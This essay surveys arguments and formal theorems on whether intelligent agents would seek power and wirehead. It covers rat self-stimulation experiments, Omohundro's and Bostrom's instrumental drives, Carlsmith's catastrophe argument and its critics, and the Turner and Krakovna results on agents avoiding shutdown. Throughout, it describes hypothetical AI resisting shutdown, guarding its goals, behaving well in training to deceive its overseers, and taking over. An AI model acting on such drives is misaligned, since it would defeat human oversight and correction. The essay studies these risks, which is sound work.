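# Power and Wireheading as Values an Intelligent Agent Would Tend to Acquire

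## The claim and the terms it needs

Many philosophers and AI researchers expect intelligent agents to seek power and to wirehead, even if their makers wanted neither. An agent seeks power when it gathers resources, influence or freedom of action. It wireheads when it produces its own reward by a short cut, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People expect power-seeking from agents with almost any goal, and wireheading from agents that learn from or work for a reward. If these predictions are right, an observer could know a good deal about what a machine, a person or an alien would pursue without knowing its ultimate goal.

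A machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would value computers only as a way to produce digits. But more computers produce more digits, so it would gather computers, then the electricity to run them, then whatever money or permission it needed to get more of both. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it couldn't compute digits while off. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might similarly take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Pi is the handier example because its digits never run out, so the machine could always use another computer, whereas a program built to solve a single problem is finished once it has the solution.

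In the other case, which is real, a rat in a box presses a lever that sends a brief electric current into its brain. The rat keeps pressing the lever even though it gets nothing else for doing so.

### The rats

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this by accident at McGill University. They meant to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed it. Olds described what happened in *Scientific American* in 1956, in a passage reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Whenever this rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. By rewarding each step in the right direction with a shock, the experimenters could steer it to almost any spot they chose. Later they deprived the rat of food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped track with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right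 arm, it received the current. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

To measure how strong the effect was, Olds and Milner let rats stimulate their own brains, in an experiment published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). They placed electrodes at different points in the brains of fifteen male rats. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for psychology students, describes the design. After three days of recovery, each rat went into a box with a lever that delivered between 0.5 and 5 volts. On each day of testing, the current was on for three hours and then off for thirty minutes, so each rat served as its own control.

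The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, responded for 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and for 6 to 21 per cent with it off. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the experimenters split each session into thirty-second intervals and counted an interval if the rat pressed the lever at least once, so a rat could score 92 per cent without pressing constantly. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, scored only 6 per cent with the current on and 3 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in a part of the hearing pathway never pressed while the current was on but did press once it was off, which suggests that they disliked the stimulation.

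Later papers give actual pressing rates. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found that when the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered current, the rate depended on where the wire ended. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour with the wire at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus (a small structure at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and other drives), and as many as 7,000 times at one site in the midbrain. A review from the University of Michigan, *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* (1965), put the top rate at 10,000 an hour, or nearly three presses a second.

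Olds also tested how much pain the rats would endure for stimulation. After three stimulations at one lever, they had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. Some rats seemed never to have enough. One with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain did tire of it. One pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for only an hour a day, but no more than that in a whole day when it had the lever all day.

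The 1954 sessions lasted a few hours, and the rats ate normally outside the box, according to SimpleStudy. The popular story that these original rats pressed the lever until they starved is false. Olds and Milner killed them afterwards to find out under a microscope where each electrode had ended up.

The starving rats seem to come from later experiments. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) cites a series of studies in which rats that could choose between food and self-stimulation chose stimulation even when this led to starvation. The paper presents its own results as a refutation of the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat, because its rats received continuous current for up to six weeks and regained the weight they lost at first. But those rats had no lever, so the experiment shows that a rat can live and eat with the current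 running and leaves open whether a rat that must work for each pulse would stop to eat. Rats also don't always prefer stimulation to food. In McMurray, Conway and Roitman's *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), rats offered a choice between brain stimulation and sugar pellets either preferred the sugar or showed no preference.

Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* for a person with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain. Wireheads in Niven's stories usually die of self-neglect. Niven explains the habit by describing laboratory rats that pressed a lever until they died, which may be how many readers came to believe that real rats did this. AI researchers later borrowed the word for systems that tamper with their own reward.

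### The vocabulary

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. A commuter picking a bus route is an agent, and so is the pi machine. Saying that the machine "wants" digits describes how it chooses, not whether it feels anything.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else. Suppose a man buys running shoes to get fit, and wants to be fit so that he can dance at his daughter's wedding. If he wants to dance there for its own sake, the dance is a final goal, and the shoes and the fitness are instrumental goals.

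A *utility function* is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A diner might give grilled fish a 10, soup a 6 and going home hungry a 0. The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because they settle which gambles the diner would take. That is the job of *expected utility*, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

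EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes it might have, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the soup is certain to be available, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the fish has run out, in which case the diner will get nothing because the kitchen will have closed by the time the waiter comes back. Ordering the fish has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the soup's 6. If the chance of getting the fish fell to one half, its expected utility would fall to 5, and the diner should order the soup. The formula doesn't restrict what the outcomes can be, so they can be dinners, digits of pi or states of the agent's own brain.

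A *reward signal* is the number a learning system receives as feedback on its behaviour, like the step count on a fitness watch whose wearer is trying to become more active. It is easy to confuse with a utility function because both attach numbers to how things are going, but the agent receives the reward signal, whereas the utility function ranks outcomes. The utility function may or may not rank a high reward highly, just as many people who wear fitness watches care about their health and hardly at all about the step count.

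Someone who cares about the step count on a fitness watch may go for a walk only to raise it. This is *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions because one expects them to score well with whatever gives the reward. The walk still does the person good. *Wireheading* means producing one's own reward or satisfaction signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to track. An example is sitting on the sofa and shaking one's wrist to raise the step count.

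The rats fit this definition fairly well. Olds suggested that the current excites cells that normally carry the effects of ordinary rewards such as food, so that a rat pressing the pedal gets the signal without eating. But the experimenters built the device and put it within the rats' reach. The experiments therefore show what some animals do once they have found such a device, but not whether an agent would set out to make one.

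*Power*, finally, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A person with a driving licence and a car can get to more places than a person with neither, and has that power even if they never drive. Power includes money, computers, political office and staying in operation, and it need not be power over other people. Formal definitions differ in how they count or weigh the outcomes.

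The *instrumental convergence thesis*, for which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known arguments, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The *orthogonality thesis*, also Bostrom's, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The two theses are independent. Instrumental convergence puts no limit on final goals, so it could hold even if every sufficiently intelligent agent had the same one. Someone who accepts both theses has reason to worry about the pi machine, because it may care only about digits however intelligent it becomes, and it will still have a use for everybody's computers.

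### Useful, pursued, valued for itself

Discussions of power-seeking often fail to separate three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that the agent would value power for itself, and would go on wanting it even if it served no other purpose. The same distinctions apply to self-stimulation, though its usefulness depends far more on what the agent wants. A stream of high reward satisfies an agent that wants high reward, but it is useless to a machine that wants digits of pi unless it leads to more digits.

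Money shows how each claim can be true without the next. An extra thousand euros a month would be useful to almost anyone. A nurse who could earn it on night shifts may turn them down because she would lose her evenings with her children, or she may never hear about the shifts. A friar who wants to feed the poor could buy a lot of bread with the money, but he declines it because he has taken a vow of poverty. An argument that an agent would pursue what is useful to it therefore needs the further premises that the agent knows the thing would help, can get it without giving up too much, and wants nothing else that conflicts with getting it.

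A couple who save for five years to buy a flat pursue money about as hard as anyone does, but they want it only for what it will buy. If the government abolished the currency and offered no exchange for the old notes, they would lose interest in the notes. A miser would still be sorry to part with them, because he values money for itself. He can do so when it is of no use to him, so the last claim does not even require the first.

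The pi machine is like the couple. Offer it a way to get just as many digits without computers, and it would let the computers go, because nothing in the story gives it a taste for them. The rat is closer to the miser. On the T-shaped track the current cost it a meal when it was hungry. And it was the current that the animals were after, not the lever: when the experimenter switched off the current on the first rat to use one, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. As far as an experiment of this kind can show, the lever was a means and the stimulation was an end. (Whether the rat enjoyed it is another matter, since wanting and liking can come apart.)

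An argument that power is useful to nearly every agent therefore does not establish that intelligent agents would come to have power among their values. It must also be shown that agents would seek power because it is useful, and that they would still want it when those reasons no longer applied.

We can also ask whether any of the three claims depends on *moral realism*, the view that some claims about what is good or right are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. None of them seems to. More computers yield more digits of pi whether or not the digits are worth having, and the miser values his banknotes without anyone concluding that banknotes are good in themselves. Still, if agents that had nothing else in common all came to value the same few things, a realist might suspect that they had discovered a truth about what is valuable, much as astronomers who independently report the same new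 star have usually seen one.

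## Why power would help with almost any goal

The idea that people want the same means to different ends dates back at least to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes gave a version of it in the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of the Difference of Manners*. He ascribed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. His main explanation was that even someone content with moderate power needs more of it to be sure of keeping what they have. He observed that even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

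Hobbes's reason for seeking more power depends on having rivals. A farmer alone on an island needs only enough land to feed himself, but with hostile neighbours he would also need a fence, a gun and eventually allies. Even then, the wish for security doesn't always make people gather power. In the same chapter, Hobbes remarked that people who love ease, or who fear wounds and death, are inclined to obey a common ruler, giving up power in exchange for the ease or safety they would have used it to get.

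The political philosopher John Rawls needed a similar idea to judge whether a society's inequalities leave everyone better off when its members want different things from life. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) listed *primary goods*, which he presumed every rational person wants because they are normally useful whatever that person's plan of life. Society distributes some of these goods, namely rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, but has less direct control over natural goods such as health and intelligence. A novelist and a surgeon may have very different ambitions, but good health and some money will help both. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as a friar who has taken a vow of poverty. Rawls was also describing human beings, who all have bodies to feed and a few decades to live, so expecting the same of minds that may have neither constraint is a much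 stronger claim.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Steve Omohundro gave a talk that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal was to play chess. He predicted that unless its designers were very careful, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His argument applied to any robot that chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal and was clever enough to identify them, however it worked inside.

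A game-playing robot would want to improve itself, because a better search algorithm only has to be found once and then helps in every later game. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this with rules, because the robot would treat a rule as another obstacle. If they gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it could build a second program to do the new computations, or add a layer on top of its code and edit that.

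An agent improving itself would also remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors exploit such mistakes when they notice them, but a machine that can inspect itself could look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to resemble maximisers of expected utility.

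A chess-playing robot would also protect its utility function. If someone changed the function so that the robot also valued checkers, it would play less chess. The altered robot wouldn't mind, but the present robot decides whether to allow the change, and it judges the two futures by the number of chess games in each.

This makes self-improvement risky, since a clumsy improvement might change the robot's goals by accident. Omohundro expected the robot to study itself closely before altering anything. Peter Salib has argued that this may not be enough, according to a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). An AI that can't control the goals of its improved successor may prefer not to create one. The AI's makers have much the same trouble controlling its goals.

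In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro explained that the robot, like the pi machine, has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If one roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill that roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it might break into computers and rob banks.

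*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes plain that the argument about the off switch applies only if being off means playing no chess. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. If its owner is about to scrap it, it will win none by giving in, but can expect to win 100 on average by resisting with a one-in-ten chance of success. But if the owner only wants to switch it off overnight to fit a faster processor, after which it would win 1,200 games, the robot should not resist.

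In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro called all these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Designers can therefore try to prevent them. The robot commits murder because its utility function contains nothing except chess. Omohundro proposed including human values in such functions and governing the machines with laws.

He also allowed three exceptions to the rule that an agent protects its utility function. An agent that wants the utility function in its memory to have the value zero for as long as possible should overwrite the function with zero. An agent short of memory might delete the parts of a long utility function that deal with situations it never expects to meet. An agent with an enemy might make itself want revenge even when retaliating leaves it worse off. If it lets the enemy see this, the enemy has a reason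 to leave it alone.

Omohundro thought such cases were odd, and credited the revenge case to Carl Shulman. That case seems likely to arise whenever agents can inspect one another's goals. None of these cases contradicts Omohundro's theory, since each agent changes its goals to serve the ones it already has. But an agent that makes itself vengeful has acquired a new final goal because having it was useful. So even a perfectly calculating agent could come to want something for its own sake that it first adopted as a means.

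### Bostrom's list

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the drives into a list of five instrumental goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do it.

*Self-preservation* is on the list because an agent with a goal that lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. *Goal-content integrity* means keeping one's final goals unchanged, which helps because an agent is more likely to keep working toward a goal if it still has that goal. A software agent that can copy itself might care more about this than about the survival of any one copy. *Cognitive enhancement* means becoming more intelligent or better informed, and *technological perfection* means finding more efficient ways to turn what one has into what one wants. The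 last item is *resource acquisition*. Bostrom argued that an agent with advanced enough technology could use matter, energy, space and time for almost any purpose.

He qualified nearly every item. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will deal with it. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may need little intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain after it fixes itself permanently to a rock. A cunning bookmaker can take money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs, but those beliefs do little harm if the agent never bets. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been right that the more efficient machines would ruin them.

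Bostrom argued that even an agent with a goal as modest as making exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit if doing so had no downside. Once it had made the paperclips, it could count them again, then build better instruments and count them once more. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but any gain would still be worth having. However, because the gains shrink towards zero, any fixed downside to each check, even a slight preference for saving electricity, would eventually make the agent stop counting.

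In his official statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that some instrumental values would make success more likely for agents with many different goals, in many different situations. He then moves from what would help an agent to what it will do, using the words "implying that" to infer that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values.

### From useful to pursued

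In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects the inference that an agent is likely to seek power because power would help it achieve its goals. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

Power can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, as the formula for expected utility shows. Suppose that having a billion dollars would add 1,000 to someone's utility, that the years of trying would subtract 50, and that the chance of success is one in ten thousand. The expected gain from trying is 0.0001 × 1,000 − 50, or −49.9, so the attempt would be a mistake even though the money would be extremely useful. People often blur this difference when they say that an AI would "have an incentive" to gain power,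 which can mean either that having power would be good for it or that pursuing power would be its best option. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources on the way to the shop.

Joe Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report on whether AI systems might take power from humanity, that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People seek power when it is easy to get, and a machine far more capable than any person might be able to get a great deal of it easily.

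Gallow's answer to this is that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to face low costs is already assuming something about its desires. He is right about some costs. A machine that hated dealing with people would dislike seeking political influence, however clever it was. But greater ability also reduces the time and materials a plan takes, and most agents could use those for something else. It is reasonable to expect that more capable agents will often give up less to gain power, though a particular agent might not.

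Even very simple learning systems sometimes seek things that are useful to them. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp and took it to keep it from the seekers. However, the game was simple, and nobody was trying to train the AIs not to take things.

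Even when power takes little effort to get, an agent may not seek it if doing so conflicts with something else it values. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it. The robbery might take him almost no time or effort, but he refrains because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot robs the bank because it values none of these, so we cannot infer from the example how an agent with a wider set of goals would behave.

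### How much power?

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several things, including power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the further claim that these agents would pursue them so far that, if the agents succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

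Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Nearly everybody pursues money to some extent, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the human race. Most people would expect to fail if they tried, but most also find the prospect unattractive.

He asks for the strongest claim because he thinks that the best-known argument for catastrophe needs it. This is Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking, which concerns the years up to 2070. In Thorstad's version it has six steps:

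1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
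6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls a system *misaligned* if it does things its designers didn't intend because of what it is trying to achieve, rather than because it is incompetent. An employee who steals from the company is closer to misaligned, while one who gives a bad presentation is incompetent. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent.

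Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It applies only to misaligned systems that understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and that misbehave by planning towards a faulty objective. He expects such systems, by default, to seek power in some circumstances. He says there could be exceptions, such as a system that runs an electrical grid and schemes to send all the current to one town, but never considers plans for gaining power. Training might produce such systems, since developers will punish any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to know that power would help and disregard this every time, which he thinks would be hard to arrange. He also says this is one of the places where the abstractions in his argument are most likely to mislead.

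Thorstad's main objection is that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The misalignment must be far worse to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The system might care much too little about whether humans lose power, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss, which he calls *rapid swamping*.

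The pi machine shows how rapid swamping could happen even to an agent with some concern for people. Suppose it values every digit equally and counts human freedom as worth a trillion digits. It leaves people alone as long as taking over the world's computers would gain it only a billion digits, but it takes over once it could gain two trillion. The agent with 32 paperclips is different because it has little to gain from further checking, so even a little concern for people could outweigh all its possible gains. Much therefore depends on whether an agent can keep putting more resources toward its goals without diminishing returns.

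Ordinary training might produce an agent as badly misaligned as this. Developers often reward something that is easier to measure than what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, designers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Systems can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Such faults may be hard to spot, especially in a system with a reason to hide them.

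Thorstad accepts all this, but he doesn't think it comes close to showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. Those systems were simple and had narrow experience, whereas language models learn from text on almost every human subject and can understand an instruction as its author meant it. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as a machine does in an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

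Carlsmith had already given the strongest reply to this kind of evidence, which is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. Clever agents trained to collect bananas in a world where they have to deal with humans might come to understand what we mean by good behaviour better than we do. They might behave well whenever we rewarded them with bananas, while caring only about bananas. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knows why giving people tumours would be wrong, but a con man who didn't care could give the same answer.

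Carlsmith adds that good behaviour during training may be poor evidence of good goals. A system that understood its situation might see that doing well in training would lead to its release, and so to more influence over the world. That would give it a reason to behave well whatever it ultimately wanted. If many possible goals would lead a system to behave well, and only a few of them are goals of behaving well for its own sake, training that selects for good behaviour could easily produce a system with one of the others. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales also stress that a system with bad goals may have reason to deceive the people who check it.

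This reply weakens Thorstad's evidence without proving his opponents' claim. It explains how a badly misaligned system could pass its tests, but it gives little idea of how often training would produce one. Carlsmith grants that once systems are sophisticated enough to understand what their trainers are selecting for, the best performers might be the ones that really want it. Goal Realization is well supported for most of the things on Bostrom's list, and Goal Pursuit is plausible for capable agents that can get power easily and have no strong objection to it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs further evidence about the goals developers are likely to instil, as Bales and colleagues also argue, because what helps with most possible goals may not help with those. Other researchers have tried to make more progress without such evidence by proving theorems about what most possible goals would favour.

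## Theorems on optimal agents and open options

Proving something about most possible goals requires an exact description of the agent's situation. Machine learning researchers usually describe it as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the *states* the world can be in, the *actions* open to the agent in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each state also has a *reward*, a number that represents how highly the agent's goal ranks being in that state. Reward here works like a utility function, and nobody has to send it to the agent as a signal.

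A robot is in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a cupboard where a switch turns the robot off for good. The other leads to a hub, a small hall with doors to a library, a kitchen and a greenhouse. Once the robot enters one of these three rooms, it stays there for ever. Being off is a state like any other, so it has a reward, which the robot counts as collecting at every later step.

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value if γ is 0.9, and about 0.1 per cent if γ is 0.5. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An *optimal* agent always acts to maximize its total discounted reward.

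### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of rewards that an agent starting in state *s* could collect, including the reward of *s* itself. That reward, R(s), is subtracted because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer affect it. E is an average over many reward functions, with the agent acting optimally for each. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, because otherwise the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

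Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the cupboard, the robot gets the same reward *r* at every step, so its discounted total is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first *r* leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. Since *r* is 1/2 on average, the cupboard has a POWER of 1/2. From the hub, the robot goes to whichever room has the highest reward and stays there. The highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average, because three random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into four pieces of equal average length, so the hub has a POWER of 3/4.

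Each extra room would add less POWER than the one before. With nine rooms, the hub would have a POWER of 9/10. POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be switched off, the cupboard would have the maximum possible POWER.

The definition also assumes knowledge that the agent may not have. Some ticket wins the lottery, and an optimal agent would choose it, but nobody would say that an ordinary player has the power to win. For such cases, Turner and colleagues offer a variant that uses the best behaviour the agent knows of instead of the best possible behaviour.

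### What "most reward functions" means

POWER is an average over goals, so the hub's higher POWER doesn't by itself make it the better choice for a robot with one particular goal. The four permanent outcomes (off, library, kitchen, greenhouse) can be ranked from best to worst in 24 ways. A very patient robot gives little weight to its brief time in the hub, so it will choose the cupboard only if being off ranks first. That happens in 6 of the rankings, and in the other 18 the robot should go to the hub. A robot with no patience (γ = 0) considers only the next state, so the rooms make no difference, and the cupboard is as likely as the hub to have the higher reward.

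An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of goals. Every outcome the agent could settle on from the second state is also available from the first, plus one more, but for most goals the first state is a longer route to the best outcome.

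Two theorems prove a link between open options and optimal behaviour under certain conditions. The first holds however patient the agent is. It requires that everything the agent could do after action B has a counterpart among the things it could do after action A, once some states are relabelled, and that the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action. Then, for most reward functions, A leads to at least as much POWER as B and is at least as likely to be optimal. In the researchers' example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately rules out every future in which the vase is whole, so for most reward functions the robot should leave it alone for now.

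The other theorem is about agents so patient that only their long-run average reward matters. Such an agent ends up either in one permanent state or in a loop of states that it repeats for ever. If one set of these final outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, the optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set for most reward functions. So these agents tend not to end up in any one permanent state when others are available, and being switched off is one permanent state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, where a ghost can kill the player and end the game, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's scoring.

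The example of the robot in the corridor requires this second theorem. The first doesn't apply because the robot has to spend a step in the hub before it reaches a room, and the cupboard side has no corresponding step.

Both theorems use "most" in an unusual sense, to mean most of the ways of assigning a fixed set of rewards to the outcomes. For example, a reward function might give 10 for being off, 5 for the library, 3 for the kitchen and 0 for the greenhouse. These four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the 10 on one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled versions, and they proved that the larger set of outcomes never loses, whatever the starting numbers.

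"Most" therefore counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely designers are to choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also proved their results only for optimal agents in worlds with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and they say they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

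### Imperfect agents and trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power depends on whether a way of making decisions is *retargetable*, not on whether it is optimal. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can make it bring about a different kind of outcome. For example, in a simplified *Pac-Man* with three possible endings (death, a cherry or an apple), there are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the endings. Death is the best ending in two of them. In each of those two, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives one of the other four.

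The general theorem has the same form. Suppose that every setting that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes can be reshuffled in *n* ways into settings that lead it to the larger set, and that no two reshufflings ever produce the same setting. Then the settings that lead to the larger set outnumber those that lead to the smaller set by at least *n* to one. For the patient robot, *n* is 3, which gives the 18 rankings against 6.

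An agent doesn't have to be good at anything to be retargetable. A program that sends the robot into the cupboard on setting 1 and to the hub on settings 2 to 6 is retargetable, though it isn't trying to maximise anything. It would not be retargetable if it sent the robot into the cupboard on every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first room for the key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms are in general more retargetable. If so, the reason agents trained at the time didn't resist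 their designers is that they couldn't carry out such plans, and more capable agents might resist.

The settings in this theorem can be the rewards that developers use in training. The count is then over ways people might train an agent rather than goals it might have, which is closer to what we want to know. But developers discard trained agents that behave badly, so the goals of the agents they keep are not arbitrary.

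In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this by counting only goals that fit the training. Their example is *CoinRun*, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would have produced the same behaviour during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

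Krakovna and Kramar's proof starts from the fact that training puts no limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited. The trained agent might find itself in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, with a goal that makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward of a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to produces a new goal that fits the training equally well but makes carrying on the best choice. With *n* such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is at least three quarters for three states, as in the corridor, and at least 99 per cent for 99 states.

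In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. A state qualifies for the swap if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If γ is 0.9, a state that takes thirty steps to reach doesn't qualify even if the agent stays there forever, because the visits add up to only about 0.47. If γ is 0.99, they add up to about 75. More patient agents therefore have more states that qualify, and the majority grows.

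Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that fit. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that γ is high, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected negative rewards in every other state would prefer to be switched off. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. This is seldom true in practice, since a robot trained in one hospital will still meet corridors, beds and people in the next.

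### From staying on to taking over

An agent that avoids being switched off may still leave everyone else alone. Thorstad therefore thinks the theorems are about the wrong question, and calls this *premise shifting*. The argument for catastrophe is incomplete without a reason to think that machines would pursue goals that disempower humanity. A machine's resistance to being switched off matters mainly once it has such goals, because it explains why people couldn't stop it.

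Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove this. Thorstad replies that POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. He adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might itself close off some of the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

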